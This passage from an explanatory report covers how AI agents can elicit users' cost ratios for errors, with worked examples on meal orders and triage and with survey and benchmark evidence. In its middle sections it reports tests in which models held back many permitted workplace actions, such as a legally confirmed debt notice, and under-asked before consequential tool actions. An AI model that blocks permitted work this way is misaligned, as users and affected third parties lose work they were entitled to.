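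Suppose a tool must guess ten preferences, and 95 percent of users want one set while 5 percent want exactly the opposite. Guessing that everyone belongs to the majority gets 9.5 preferences right on average. One question would identify the user's group and get all ten right, but if asking counts against the tool as much as one wrong guess, its score drops to 9. The tool should therefore ask nothing, even though the minority then gets nothing it wants. Questions are also useless when preferences within each group vary so much that one answer reveals little about the others.

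The same thing can happen with error costs. If 5 percent of clinics have a ratio of two and the rest have a ratio of ten, asking about a patient with a 20 percent risk saves the equivalent of only 0.02 unnecessary referrals on average. But if the agent doesn't ask, each clinic with a ratio of two loses the equivalent of 0.4 unnecessary referrals on every such patient.

A designer who dislikes unequal results among users may want the agent to ask more questions. Park and colleagues tested this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, subtracting 0.3 of a correct guess for each question. The best number of questions was four when only the average mattered, nine when aversion to inequality was fairly high, and ten when it was higher still. In their theoretical model, where the penalty per question is larger, the best number first rises as aversion grows, then falls because the questions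 themselves leave everyone worse off.

The agent can state the ratio of error costs it has assumed and let users with unusual costs object. This takes less effort than asking every user, but it works only if those users read and understand the statement.

### Do agents ask before consequential actions?

Tests from 2026 suggest that agents often ask too little when carrying out a task and hold back too much when judging a proposed action. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios about files, purchases, messages and similar tasks. Each model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Matched pairs of scenarios differed in one feature, such as whether the agent would move a file to the trash or delete it permanently.

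Models acted 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was made irreversible and 0 to 65 points less often when the stakes were raised. Making the result visible to other people had almost no effect. These figures are rough, because over half of the pairs of cases used to test stakes and reversibility also differed in some other way. When only the remaining pairs are counted, the effect of higher stakes falls from 42 to 12 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and rises to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8.

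All ten models asked less often when they had to do the task with tools than when they only had to judge it. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5 percent of the cases it judged, but ended only 4.2 percent of the same tasks with a question when it used tools. The tool version also did not show the proposed action or mention permission, so it is unclear what caused the drop.

The three models that Pochampally tested decided correctly at least 97 percent of the time when given a written rule about when to ask. A developer could therefore calculate in advance which decisions justify a question and give the agent explicit instructions. That seems safer than relying on the agent to notice a missing cost, which small models often failed to do even when prompted to check.

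Serdar and Mertayak (2026), in *SteerBench-Work*, found the opposite error. Each model read about an action that an agent was about to take at work, along with the evidence, and decided whether to proceed or hold for review. Asking a question counted as holding. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models held 28.1 percent of the actions that should have gone ahead and allowed 1.0 percent of those that should not have.

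In one case, an agent was about to send a single debt notice after signed checks had confirmed its legal basis, the recipient's records and due process. The model still held the notice back in 24 of the 30 combinations. The size of the imbalance depends on how the researchers count. The rates were 19.4 and 1.25 percent when they excluded 17 scenarios in which the test software had added its own risk warning, and 41.1 and 0.36 percent when they treated the majority view of three other raters as correct.

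The models may have put too much weight on unsafe actions, or they may have overestimated the risk after seeing evidence that had resolved it. Serdar and Mertayak didn't ask the models for probabilities, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. Asking the user about costs would help only with the first problem.

The two tests don't contradict each other, because SteerBench-Work covers only judgments about described actions, and Pochampally's models were also more cautious in that setting. Both tests concern permission to act, and neither measures whether an agent asks how bad each error would be.

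### When nobody answers

An agent that can't ask can still give advice that depends on the costs. For a patient with a 20 percent risk, it could say, "Go to the emergency department if missing an emergency would be more than four times as bad as an unnecessary trip. Otherwise, stay home and watch for these symptoms." The user doesn't need to know the exact ratio, only whether it is above or below four. The agent could recommend 100 meals if a missing meal is as bad as a surplus one, 120 if it is three times as bad, and 138 if it is nine times as bad.

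An agent that has to act by itself needs a default. Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system in a high-stakes setting ask for clarification or apply a clearly stated default that prioritizes safety. Such a default makes sense for a person deciding whether to get chest pain checked, because an unnecessary trip usually does far less harm than a missed heart attack.

But a cautious default can harm people outside the conversation. Suppose the remote clinic sees 100 patients who each have a 20 percent risk. A default ratio of ten sends all of them to hospital, which avoids 20 missed emergencies but causes 80 unnecessary transfers. By the clinic's own ratio of two, those transfers do as much harm as 40 missed emergencies, for example because the ambulance is away when somebody else needs it. Sending everyone therefore does twice as much harm as sending no one, even though it looks safer for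 each patient. Holding back every doubtful action at work does similar hidden harm, such as delaying payments and repairs.

An agent can take a reversible step while it waits for the user's answer. For example, it can reserve 138 meals if the caterer allows free changes until Friday, or move a file to the trash instead of deleting it. Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when a system is uncertain. When his LookOut system couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar to the relevant week and let the user choose. Waiting for a reply is itself irreversible when a patient may be deteriorating, so the reversible step may be to call an ambulance that the clinic can cancel.

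The agent also has to decide what to do if it asks and gets no reply. LookOut waited for a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, which was reasonable because a user could easily create the appointment later. In an emergency, the same policy would mean doing nothing whenever the user didn't reply. An agent should say in the question what it will do without an answer, for instance "I'll order 138 meals at noon unless you tell me otherwise."

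### Whose costs count?

An agent can rely on the user's answer alone when the user bears the cost of both errors, as an event organizer largely does. In triage, the costs fall on several people, and Yamin and colleagues point out that no single trade-off is right for everyone. A busy city hospital, an isolated clinic, a worried parent and whoever pays for the care could each reasonably weigh the two errors differently.

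Some of these disagreements arise because each person leaves out somebody else's costs. Suppose a missed emergency would cost a child 10, and an unnecessary trip would cost the parent 0.2 and other patients 0.8 in longer waits. If the parent counts only the family's costs, a miss is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary trip, so the parent should go if the risk is above 2 percent. If the hospital counts everyone's costs, a miss is ten times as bad, and the threshold is 9 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, the parent would choose to go and the hospital would prefer that they stay home, even if both agreed on all these figures. An agent that asked only the parent would not learn about the cost to other patients.

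Averaging the ratios of the people involved doesn't resolve the conflict, because the result again depends on which cost is held fixed. Suppose a parent considers a miss 50 times as bad as an unnecessary trip, and a payer considers it twice as bad. Averaging gives a threshold of about 4 percent if the cost of an unnecessary trip is held fixed, and about 21 percent if the cost of a miss is. Choosing between these thresholds requires judging how one person's losses compare with another's, and the agent can't settle that by asking either of them.

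One view is that a personal advisor should serve its user, as patients expect a private doctor to, and leave hospitals to protect their own capacity. This is reasonable while few people use the advisor, but a service that advises millions can fill emergency departments. Another view is that a public service should apply one ratio to everyone, which treats patients equally but ignores differences in how they value the outcomes. Under either view, an agent that presents itself as the patient's advisor shouldn't apply an insurer's ratio without saying so, because the patient will assume the advice reflects their own interests.

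As a compromise, the institution can set a range of cost ratios and let the user choose within it. If a hospital allows ratios from 5 to 20, the referral threshold can range from about 17 percent down to 5 percent. The agent should then ask a patient with a 10 percent risk, because the answer could change the recommendation, but not a patient with a risk of 3 or 30 percent.

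## Which questions bring out a cost ratio the user has not stated?

An agent can ask for a user's cost ratio directly, but people seem to find it easier to choose between concrete outcomes. Each choice shows only whether the ratio is above or below some value, so the agent may need to ask several questions. It can also estimate the ratio from the user's past decisions, although a user who always orders too much may have a bad forecast. No one seems to have published a test of whether language models can learn error-cost ratios from real users in any of these ways. The evidence comes mainly from medical surveys, economic forecasts and research on classifiers.

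### Four kinds of question

An agent advising a clinician on triage could ask any of these:

| Method | Sample question | Answer | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ratio | "How many times as bad is a missed emergency as an unnecessary referral?" | "Ten" | 10 |
| Indifference | "How many unnecessary referrals would you accept to avoid one missed emergency?" | "Up to ten" | 10 |
| Switching probability | "How likely must an emergency be before you refer the patient?" | "9 percent" | 0.91/0.09, or about 10 |
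| Choice of outcomes | "Among 1,000 patients, would you rather miss 20 emergencies and refer 100 people unnecessarily, or miss 10 and refer 180?" | "Miss 10" | Above 80/10 = 8 |

We can ask a clinician how many unnecessary referrals they would accept to avoid one missed emergency. If their limit is ten, they consider a miss ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. We can also ask how probable an emergency must be before they would refer the patient. If that probability is p, they consider a miss (1 − p)/p times as bad. Or we can ask them to choose between two sets of outcomes. If they accept 80 more unnecessary referrals to avoid ten misses, they consider each miss at least eight times as bad.

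Rounding a switching probability distorts the implied cost ratio most when costs are very lopsided. A clinician who says "5 percent" after rounding to the nearest 5 could mean anything from 2.5 to 7.5 percent, which implies a cost ratio between about 12 and 39. A clinician who says "20 times as bad" after rounding to the nearest ten could mean a ratio from 15 to 25, which implies a switching probability between about 4 and 6 percent.

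### Narrowing the ratio by halving

An agent that asks only yes-or-no questions can find the ratio by binary search. Suppose the ratio is between 1 and 100. The agent first asks whether the clinician would accept 10 unnecessary referrals to avoid one missed emergency. If the clinician says yes, the ratio is between 10 and 100, and the agent asks about 32. If the clinician then says no to 32, no to 18 and yes to 13, the ratio is between 13 and 18, and the threshold for referral is between about 5 and 7 percent. Each question splits the remaining range into two parts that span the same factor, so four questions always narrow a range of 1 to 100 to a factor of about 1.3.

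Health researchers use a similar method. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* asked participants to compare programs that would give different numbers of people extra years of life. It was difficult to state the number that would make two programs equally good, so the researchers narrowed it down through a series of choices. They also reversed the order of the tasks for some participants, because answers can drift toward the first number presented.

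People's answers become less reliable as the search gets close to their true ratio. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, participants repeated one of the last choices in such a search and made the same choice 70.8 percent of the time. If mistakes were independent and equally likely both times, about 18 percent of the answers would have been mistakes. Late mistakes do little harm because the two options are almost equally good. A mistake on the first question is much worse because a simple binary search never returns to the half it has ruled out. An agent should repeat an early question or check the final ratio in another way.

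### Metric elicitation

Metric elicitation applies binary search to a user's choices between tables of errors. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) develops the theory for yes-or-no classifiers, such as a system that flags possible cancers. The user compares two confusion matrices, each counting the correct decisions, missed cases and false alarms a classifier would produce.

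Each decision threshold produces a different table. As the threshold rises from 0 to 100 percent, false alarms fall and misses rise, so the user finds the tables better up to some point and then worse. The threshold the user likes best determines the cost ratio. To find it, the user compares the tables for five evenly spaced thresholds, each with the next. These four comparisons show which half of the range contains the best threshold, and the process is then repeated on that half.

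Narrowing the threshold to within 5 percentage points takes five rounds (20 comparisons), and getting to within half a point takes only three more (12 comparisons). Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons grows with the logarithm of the precision, and that no method can improve on this rate.

The proof assumes that the user cares only about the numbers in the table and, in the basic version, that twice as many misses are twice as bad. It also requires good probability estimates, since the tables must be ones that a real classifier could produce. The proof allows wrong answers only when two tables are almost equally good. The possible error in the recovered weights grows with the square root of the gap that the user can't reliably detect, so making that gap four times smaller only halves the possible error.

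Hiranandani and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, computer programs that answered according to preset weights, and it recovered those weights almost exactly. This confirms that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but real people can also misjudge tables that differ a lot.

In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022), Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues tested the method with ten people, who chose between systems for diagnosing breast cancer. Flow charts and bar charts showed each system's results per 100 patients. The recovered weights imply that six participants regarded a missed cancer as 6 or 7 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio was about 2 for two participants and 31 for the other two.

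Each participant then compared 15 random pairs of tables. Each person's recovered ratio predicted between 73 and 100 percent of their choices, and at least 87 percent for nine of the ten participants. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline for these figures. Most of the ratios were so similar that assigning everyone a ratio of 7 might have predicted the choices nearly as well. The trial tested the ratios only against answers of the same kind given minutes later, so it can't show that they were right.

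The high ratios are imprecise too. The search stopped when the range of possible thresholds was about 3 percentage points wide. For the two people with a ratio of 31, the range was 1.6 to 4.7 percent, so their ratios could have been anywhere from 20 to 63. The participants were graduates aged 25 to 28 making hypothetical choices. Hiranandani's *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (2021) describes the study as preliminary.

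In interviews afterward, every participant knew which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. They agreed that comparing tables was easier. This is a good reason to prefer comparisons, though an easier question doesn't necessarily get a more accurate answer. Participants also said it would have helped to read what each error would mean for the patient. An agent should therefore explain what happens after a false alarm, such as a biopsy and two weeks of worry, before asking how many false alarms a user would accept.

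The tables should also be realistic. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) argues that abstract tables of possibly unrealistic numbers are not very practical, and proposes showing users typical scenarios instead. Users may also care about more than errors, such as a system's price. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) extends the theory to comparisons that include additional costs and rewards.

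### Learning from past decisions

An agent with a record of a user's forecasts or orders may be able to estimate the ratio without asking. Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, showed how to do this for forecasters who use their information well. The method is to find the loss function under which the forecaster's pattern of errors would be the best achievable.

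If costs are proportional to the size of the error, the agent can use the ordering rule in reverse to infer the cost ratio from past orders. An organizer who had enough food at 90 of 100 events acted as if a missing meal were nine times as bad as a wasted one. If costs grow with the square of the error, the agent should compare the total number of wasted meals with the total number of missing meals instead of counting events. An organizer with 900 wasted meals and 100 missing ones acted as if the squared shortage mattered nine times as much as the squared surplus.

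Short records are of little use for estimating the cost ratio. If the organizer had enough food at 9 of 10 events, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1 to almost 400. If there was enough at 90 of 100 events, it runs from about 5 to 19.

In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2005), Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann applied the method to 108 professional forecasters of US economic growth. Ninety of them predicted too little growth on average. Tests that assumed both kinds of error were equally bad rejected the hypothesis of rationality for 19 to 56 forecasters, depending on which past information the test used. When the tests allowed for lopsided costs, most versions rejected it about as often as expected by chance, or less often.

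Mild asymmetry was enough to explain the forecasts. Most forecasters acted as if predicting too much growth was between 1 and 2.3 times as bad as predicting too little. The asymmetry may depend partly on the forecaster's job. In a smaller survey, tests rejected the hypothesis that a forecaster was rational and treated both errors as equally bad for 6 of 15 bank forecasters, 1 of 12 industry forecasters and none of 6 academics. Academics probably have less reason to fear one kind of error more than the other, but these groups are too small to be conclusive.

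A forecaster can't excuse every mistake by claiming lopsided costs. If the ratio is fixed, the same value should explain the errors after both good and bad years. If errors after good years imply a ratio of three and those after bad years imply one half, the forecaster is probably misusing information. But Elliott and colleagues warn that their tests have little power to detect such misuse in records as short as an individual forecaster's.

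An organizer who deliberately orders extra food and one who overestimates turnout can also leave identical records. At the original event, a cautious organizer forecasts turnout correctly, regards a missing meal as nine times as bad as a wasted one, and orders 138 meals. A mistaken organizer thinks the two errors are equally bad but expects 138 guests, and so also orders 138. Both have enough food at 90 percent of events, so an agent that looked only at orders and turnouts would infer a ratio of nine for both. If both are told that turnout averages 100, the mistaken organizer should reduce the order to 100, while the cautious one should still order 138.

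The two faults can also cancel each other out. An organizer who expects only 62 guests and adds a margin of 38 meals will order 100, the same as someone with an accurate forecast and a cost ratio of one. Elliott and colleagues found that standard tests can miss even a large bias in this situation.

Comparing events with different amounts of uncertainty may help to separate the explanations. For the board dinner described earlier, where the standard deviation is only 5, the cautious organizer would order 106 meals, while a mistaken organizer who always expects 38 guests too many would still order 138. This comparison doesn't work if the mistaken organizer's overestimate grows with the uncertainty. Patton and Timmermann's approach assumes less about the forecaster's costs but more about the process that generates the outcomes. The easiest solution is for an agent to ask the user, "How many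 guests do you expect?" The logit method for models also separates beliefs from costs, since it involves asking the model for the probability in a separate conversation.

### Why people's answers vary

Surveys about cancer screening show how much the answer can depend on the question. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* compares studies of how many false positives people would accept to avoid one cancer death. One study estimated that women would accept about 48 for breast cancer. Another asked women directly about breast cancer, and 63 percent considered 500 or more reasonable. The ovarian cancer study itself arrived at 205. These studies asked different people, so the format of the questions may explain only part of the gap.

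The round numbers in a questionnaire can also obscure the ratio. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening* gives more detail on the direct survey, conducted in the United States in 2000. Of its 479 respondents, 80 percent would accept at least 100 false positives per life saved, 63 percent at least 500, and 37 percent at least 10,000. About a quarter of respondents therefore had a limit somewhere between 500 and 10,000, so their ratio is known only to within a factor of 20. The survey gives no upper limit for the 37 percent who would accept at least 10,000.

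A question asked in percentages can be even more misleading when the event is rare. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, patients and professionals considered a scan that would raise the share of bowel cancers detected by 10 percentage points but give more healthy people false alarms. The typical participant would accept an increase of up to 45 percentage points in the share of healthy people falsely alarmed. About 0.2 percent of those screened have cancer, so among 10,000 people, a scan at that limit would find 2 more cancers and cause about 4,500 more false alarms, a ratio of about 2,250 false alarms per extra cancer found.

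For polyps, growths that can become cancerous, the typical limit was 15 points and the ratio was only 6. For cancer, the limit was three times as high but the ratio was 375 times as high, almost entirely because cancer is far rarer than polyps. Participants may have taken this fully into account, since cancer is much more serious than a polyp. But if they focused mainly on the percentages, the ratio of 2,250 reflects how rare cancer is more than how much they value finding it. An agent could test this by asking again in numbers of people: "Would you accept 4,500 false alarms to find 2 more cancers?"

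Patients and professionals also disagreed, with the typical patient willing to accept 4,250 false alarms for each extra cancer found and the typical professional 1,250. At least a quarter of the patients would accept more than 4,250, the highest number the scale could measure. An agent that learned the ratio from a doctor could give advice that many patients would find not cautious enough.

The format of a question also affects whether people contradict themselves. *An Examination of Consistency in the Incremental Approach to Willingness to Pay* compared how people ranked dental services with how much they said they would pay for them. When asked the standard questions, 72 percent gave amounts that conflicted with their ranking, compared with 11 percent when asked an incremental version.

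An agent can check for framing effects by asking the question in reverse. Suppose an organizer would accept up to nine wasted meals to feed one more guest. The same organizer should then accept up to ten more hungry guests to save 90 meals. If the organizer says "no more than two", the ratio is 45 meals per guest instead of nine. The reversed question makes the hungry guests sound like a deliberate sacrifice, and the organizer may need to see both versions to decide which answer to keep.

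A user's cost ratio can reasonably change with the size of the error. An organizer might accept 9 wasted meals to feed one guest but 2,000 to feed fifty, which is 40 per guest. Both answers are sensible if fifty hungry guests would ruin the event, because the cost of a shortage then grows faster than the number of hungry guests. The agent should then ask about shortages of the size it expects rather than average the two ratios.

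### Language models as questioners and stand-ins

A language model could ask these questions in ordinary conversation and explain what each error would involve. It first has to identify which cost is missing. Yamin and colleagues trained small models to do this, but in their examples the costs come from the prompt rather than from a user's answers.

Questions can also make users less careful about the recommendation that follows. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with 180 people on everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half of them answered two questions about their preferences before they saw the assistant's recommendation. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the instructions.

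| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions made people feel better understood and more satisfied. People also accepted more recommendations, and some of that increase was justified because the recommendations fitted their preferences better. But people were more likely to miss a fault in a part of the recommendation that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60 percent of the recommendations with such a fault, compared with 43 percent when the fault was in another part. In one case, the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install a smart lock themselves. It followed the answer, but chose a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week.

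The assistant always followed the participants' answers, so the experiment can't show what happens when an assistant asks a question and then ignores the reply. People might notice this more easily because it contradicts what they had just said, or they might assume the assistant had used their answer and check even less. An agent would make this mistake if it asked about missing meals and then ordered enough for the average turnout. The mistake is realistic because the models respond only weakly to stated costs. Zheng and colleagues' participants also had nothing at stake, and might have checked more carefully if they had been spending their own money.

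Some systems have a language model guess the user's preferences from a short description instead of asking the user. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such guesses agree with each other. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences, then asked how much the person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another.

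The answers should be consistent with each other. Suppose a model estimates that a person would pay up to $200 for one hotel room and $150 for another, and both are on sale for $120. The price of the first room should then have to rise by $50 before the person finds the two equally attractive. If the model estimates $90 instead, no single set of values can explain its answers.

For five of the six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the answers were inconsistent in all nine combinations of item type and personal description. Even the best-fitting values were typically off by 2 to 6 percent of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 percent for hotels. In 2 to 13 percent of comparisons, depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favored opposite offers. For Qwen 3.6 27B, the test detected inconsistency in only four of the nine combinations,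 but this model had the largest misfit for hotels. Its answers probably varied so much from run to run that the inconsistency was hard to detect.

Ford and colleagues collected no answers from people, who are often inconsistent too, so it is unclear whether the models are less consistent than the users they would replace. They also didn't ask about error costs, but a model that guesses how bad each error would be for a user could have the same problem. UtilityBench's costs, which come from models' comparisons, might depend on the format of those comparisons. A developer could check by asking a model, in separate conversations, for the cost of a missing meal, the cost of a wasted one, and the ratio between them. If the answers are $45, $5 and "four times as bad", they conflict, and the developer shouldn't rely on any of them.

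### A conversation about the meal order

For the original event, an agent could combine an indifference question with a choice of outcomes. It might begin, "I expect about 100 guests, but it could easily be 70 or 130. How many wasted meals would you accept to feed one more guest?" If the organizer says, "Maybe five," the best order at that ratio is 129 meals.

The organizer may not have a clear idea of what "five" leads to, so before ordering, the agent should show the result next to some alternatives: "Here is what I expect from each order over 100 events like this one. Which do you prefer?"

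| Meals ordered | Events with enough food | Guests left without a meal | Wasted meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129 | 83 | 266 | 3,166 |
| 138 | 90 | 147 | 3,947 |
| 150 | 95 | 59 | 5,059 |

Suppose the organizer replies, "Running out at 17 events is too many. I'd go with 138." Ordering 138 instead of 129 wastes 781 more meals to feed 119 more guests, so the organizer's ratio must be above 781/119, or about 6.6, which means the first answer of five was too low. Ordering 150 would waste another 1,112 meals to feed another 88 guests, and the organizer turned that down, so the ratio must be below about 13.

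People sometimes choose the middle option because it seems like a safe compromise. The agent could check for this by offering 120, 129 and 138 meals, which puts 138 at the end of the list. If the organizer still chooses 138, the agent can stop asking about the ratio. For any ratio from 6.6 to 13, the best order is between about 134 and 144 meals, and ordering 138 would cost at most about one wasted meal more.

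The agent could then say, "I'll order 138 meals, which is the right number if a missing meal is about nine times as bad as a wasted one. You would still run out at about one event in ten, and when you did, about 14 guests on average would get no meal. Is that acceptable?" If the organizer says two or three hungry guests would be fine but 14 would be a disaster, a single ratio is not enough, and the agent should ask how many wasted meals they would accept to avoid a shortage of that size.
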